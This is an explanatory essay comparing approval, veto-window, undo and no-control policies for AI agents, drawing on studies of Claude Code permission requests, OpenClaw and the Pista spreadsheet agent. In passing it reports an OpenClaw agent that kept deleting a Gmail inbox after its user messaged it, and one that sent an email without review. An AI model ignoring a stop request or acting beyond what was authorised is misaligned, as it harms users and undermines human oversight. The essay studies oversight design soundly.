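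Suppose the surveyor sees 60% of notices in time and, when she does, catches 70% of mistakes. She then stops 42% of all mistakes, and the average time lost is about 3.8 minutes per email, compared with 2.3 for asking. However, the figure for asking excludes any time lost by waiting for her answer. If she is in meetings all morning, an unanswered question holds up the email and everything that depends on it. Once the time lost to such delays averages more than about a minute and a half per email, the veto window becomes the better choice.

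When LookOut asked a question and got no reply, it apologised and disappeared without acting. Taking silence as permission is reasonable for a routine email the surveyor has asked for, but much less so for a payment she has never discussed.

The veto window should also be longer when she has more to read. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer emails before turning to their calendars, and had LookOut delay its offers to match. A designer could set veto windows the same way, allowing a minute for a one-line confirmation and an hour for a report.

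### Do people read what they approve?

Asking first is worthwhile if users catch 70% of mistakes but not if they catch 10%, and there is now some evidence about where real users fall. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

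A better test is to insert a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, who knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

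In the illustrative calculation, if the agent asks first and the surveyor catches 13.6% of mistakes, the time lost is 5.7 minutes, only slightly better than with no control. If she catches only 5%, the loss rises to 6.2 minutes, which is worse than not asking, because the half minute she spends on each request outweighs the time saved by the few mistakes she stops.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support its move to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A check that good would reduce the time lost in the illustration to about 0.66 minutes, close to the figure for undo, though this leaves out the time people lose when it blocks something harmless.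 An automated check can detect a command that wipes a disk, but it cannot detect the surveyor's preference for Wednesday if she has never mentioned it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Frequent permission requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

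People look harder at some requests than at others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks and 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of this gap must exist because plans are easier to disagree with. A plan involves choices about what the user wants, which she knows best, whereas a single command is usually either safe or hard to understand. Still, the gap suggests asking the surveyor one question about how to deliver the report instead of ten about the individual steps, although her approval of the plan would not protect her from a mistake in carrying it out.

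### Watching instead of approving

Some people who stop approving each action may watch the agent and interrupt it instead. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

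Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, is more sceptical, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures. The rate of interruption nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone, and nobody measured how many of those turns contained a mistake. An agent that no longer stops for approval also gives its user more chances to interrupt.

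Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), while another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to spot a problem. Interrupting also works only if the agent stops, and the OpenClaw agent that was deleting a Gmail inbox kept going when its user messaged it.

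The agent can also choose when to stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. This roughly fits Horvitz's thresholds, under which an agent should ask more when it is less sure what its user wants. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

In the same study's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the surveyor's assistant followed that pattern and asked only about irreversible actions, it would ask her roughly eight questions per thousand actions. Answering them would take her about four minutes, compared with more than eight hours if it asked about every action.

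That saving depends on the kind of work and on how one classifies the actions. Almost half of the actions in the sample were software engineering, where most changes are to files, and Claude itself judged which actions were irreversible. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, a policy that based its requests on reversibility asked about as often as one that asked before every change. An assistant that mostly writes to clients would have to ask far more often than one that mostly edits drafts.

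### Does an easy undo make people plan less?

The cost comparison assumes a fixed error rate of 2%, but people may take less care over a request if they know they can reverse the result. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested a similar idea with people solving problems themselves, predicting that they would think more and act less when each action took more time or effort. In the first experiment, participants solved a puzzle by sliding and jumping pieces. When only the undo command took more time or effort to use, they planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

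Two further experiments locked the computer for a while after every action. The delay had the same effect on a sliding-tile puzzle and on a task resembling office administration. *The role of interface style in planning* describes the distinction behind these results: people who plan use detailed strategies from memory and find shorter solutions than people who rely on what the screen shows them, who search more.

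So if the surveyor can restore her report with one click, she might type "tidy this up" without deciding what she wants, then spend the afternoon rejecting versions. But a shorter solution is not necessarily a quicker one, and someone who tries ten arrangements may find a better one than someone who carefully plans just one. The participants in these experiments also made their own moves rather than instructing an agent, so the effect of an easy undo on the surveyor's requests is a guess.

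With the illustrative figures, the effect would have to raise the error rate from 2% to almost 7% before acting with an undo was no better than careful approval at 2%. A designer worried about this effect can also encourage planning without making undo worse, for example by having the assistant show the surveyor its assumptions before it starts.

### Objections to an email that was good enough

People dislike some things about an agent acting alone that can't be measured in minutes. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. All had used chatbots, but none had used an agent like this one. After each task, they answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how successful the task was, how much they trusted the agent, and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

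| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students were concerned that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret an action because they had not authorised it, even if the agent did it competently. Milder cases appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

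One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. These views can be reconciled, because the student had decided to send an email but had not approved that particular one. The student was the author, in the sense used here, of the decision to write to the professor, but it is doubtful that the student was also the author of what the professor read.

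The study offers weaker evidence that students minded the lack of permission more than the quality of the work. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the distrust may have come from the email itself. Pochampally and colleagues tried to separate irreversibility from high stakes by comparing the email with the assignment check, which they considered the riskier task. But in that task OpenClaw only identified a file and submitted nothing, so the students could still check its answer. The researchers accept that the two tasks differ in several ways, and that a better experiment would vary reversibility and visibility to outsiders separately.

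The students' strong preference for approval also concerned only one email. The testers in Anthropic's study performed worst after 50 requests. A student who wants to check the first email to a professor may well approve the fiftieth without reading it. This is a reason for the agent to ask for approval only on emails that matter.

### Stopping at every step

Asking for approval can give people a chance to change the work as well as catch mistakes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that combines regular pauses with an undo. After each step, Pista pauses, explains what it did and why, and shows the formula and the cells it affects. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or continue. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old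 one, so the user can switch between the two versions.

When eight people tested an early version of Pista, too many small steps interrupted their work, while large steps were difficult to check. Five of the eight also hesitated to make corrections because they could not predict what else would change. Pista now stops only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups minor operations together.

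Sabouri and colleagues then asked 16 people to complete one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards.

| Measure | Pista | All changes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Instructions given | 3.18 | 4.00 |
| Average length of an instruction | 13 words | 28 words |

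People felt more in control with Pista, and 12 of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the spreadsheet. They also explained in more detail what the agent had done. But they met barely more of the requirements, and with so few participants, the difference in problems detected could easily be due to chance. One participant said that trusting Pista more made them feel less need to check thoroughly. The added trust is a mixed result, since roughly half of the requirements remained unmet with or without Pista.

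Because Pista added pauses, explanations, local corrections and branches together, the experiment also cannot show which of them made people feel more in control. The branches may have mattered most, because 15 of the 16 participants used them. If so, people valued stopping at every step partly because they could go back.

### Choosing between the policies

These results favour different policies for different actions by the same agent:

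| Policy | Better when | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | A mistake would be costly and impossible to repair, questions are rare, and the user can judge the answer from what she sees | Requests are so frequent that she approves them by habit, or the work cannot wait for her |
| Announce, then act unless vetoed | The action is probably wanted and hard to reverse, but a short delay does little harm | She does not see the notice in time, or silence is a poor sign of consent |
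| Act and offer an undo | Mistakes are visible and cheap to reverse, and the result is easier to judge than a description of it | Other people have already seen or relied on the result, or nobody notices the mistake |
| Act without a control | A mistake would cost less than the attention needed to prevent or reverse it | Small mistakes accumulate, or the designer has underestimated what one could cost |

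The designer can combine these approaches. The surveyor's assistant might rename files without comment, rewrite the report and offer an undo, hold routine emails for ten minutes so the surveyor can stop them, and ask before it sends an attachment to anyone outside the firm.

An undo helps only if the user notices the mistake. Suppose the assistant leaves a damp reading out of the report. The saved copy makes the omission reversible, but if the surveyor notices only 20% of such omissions, acting with an undo loses an average of 4.8 minutes per action instead of 0.69. Noticing also affects Horvitz's threshold for acting. If she notices only half of the unwanted actions, the undo cuts the average loss from wrongly acting from 1 to 0.6 rather than to 0.2, so the assistant should be about 55% sure before it acts, rather than 29%.

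For asking first to help, the assistant would have to show her what had changed, with any deleted measurements at the top. She still could not see the missing reading if the request only read "Save the revised report?" She could also compare a few finished reports with her site notes each month to see how many omissions she had overlooked and whether the undo was still enough.
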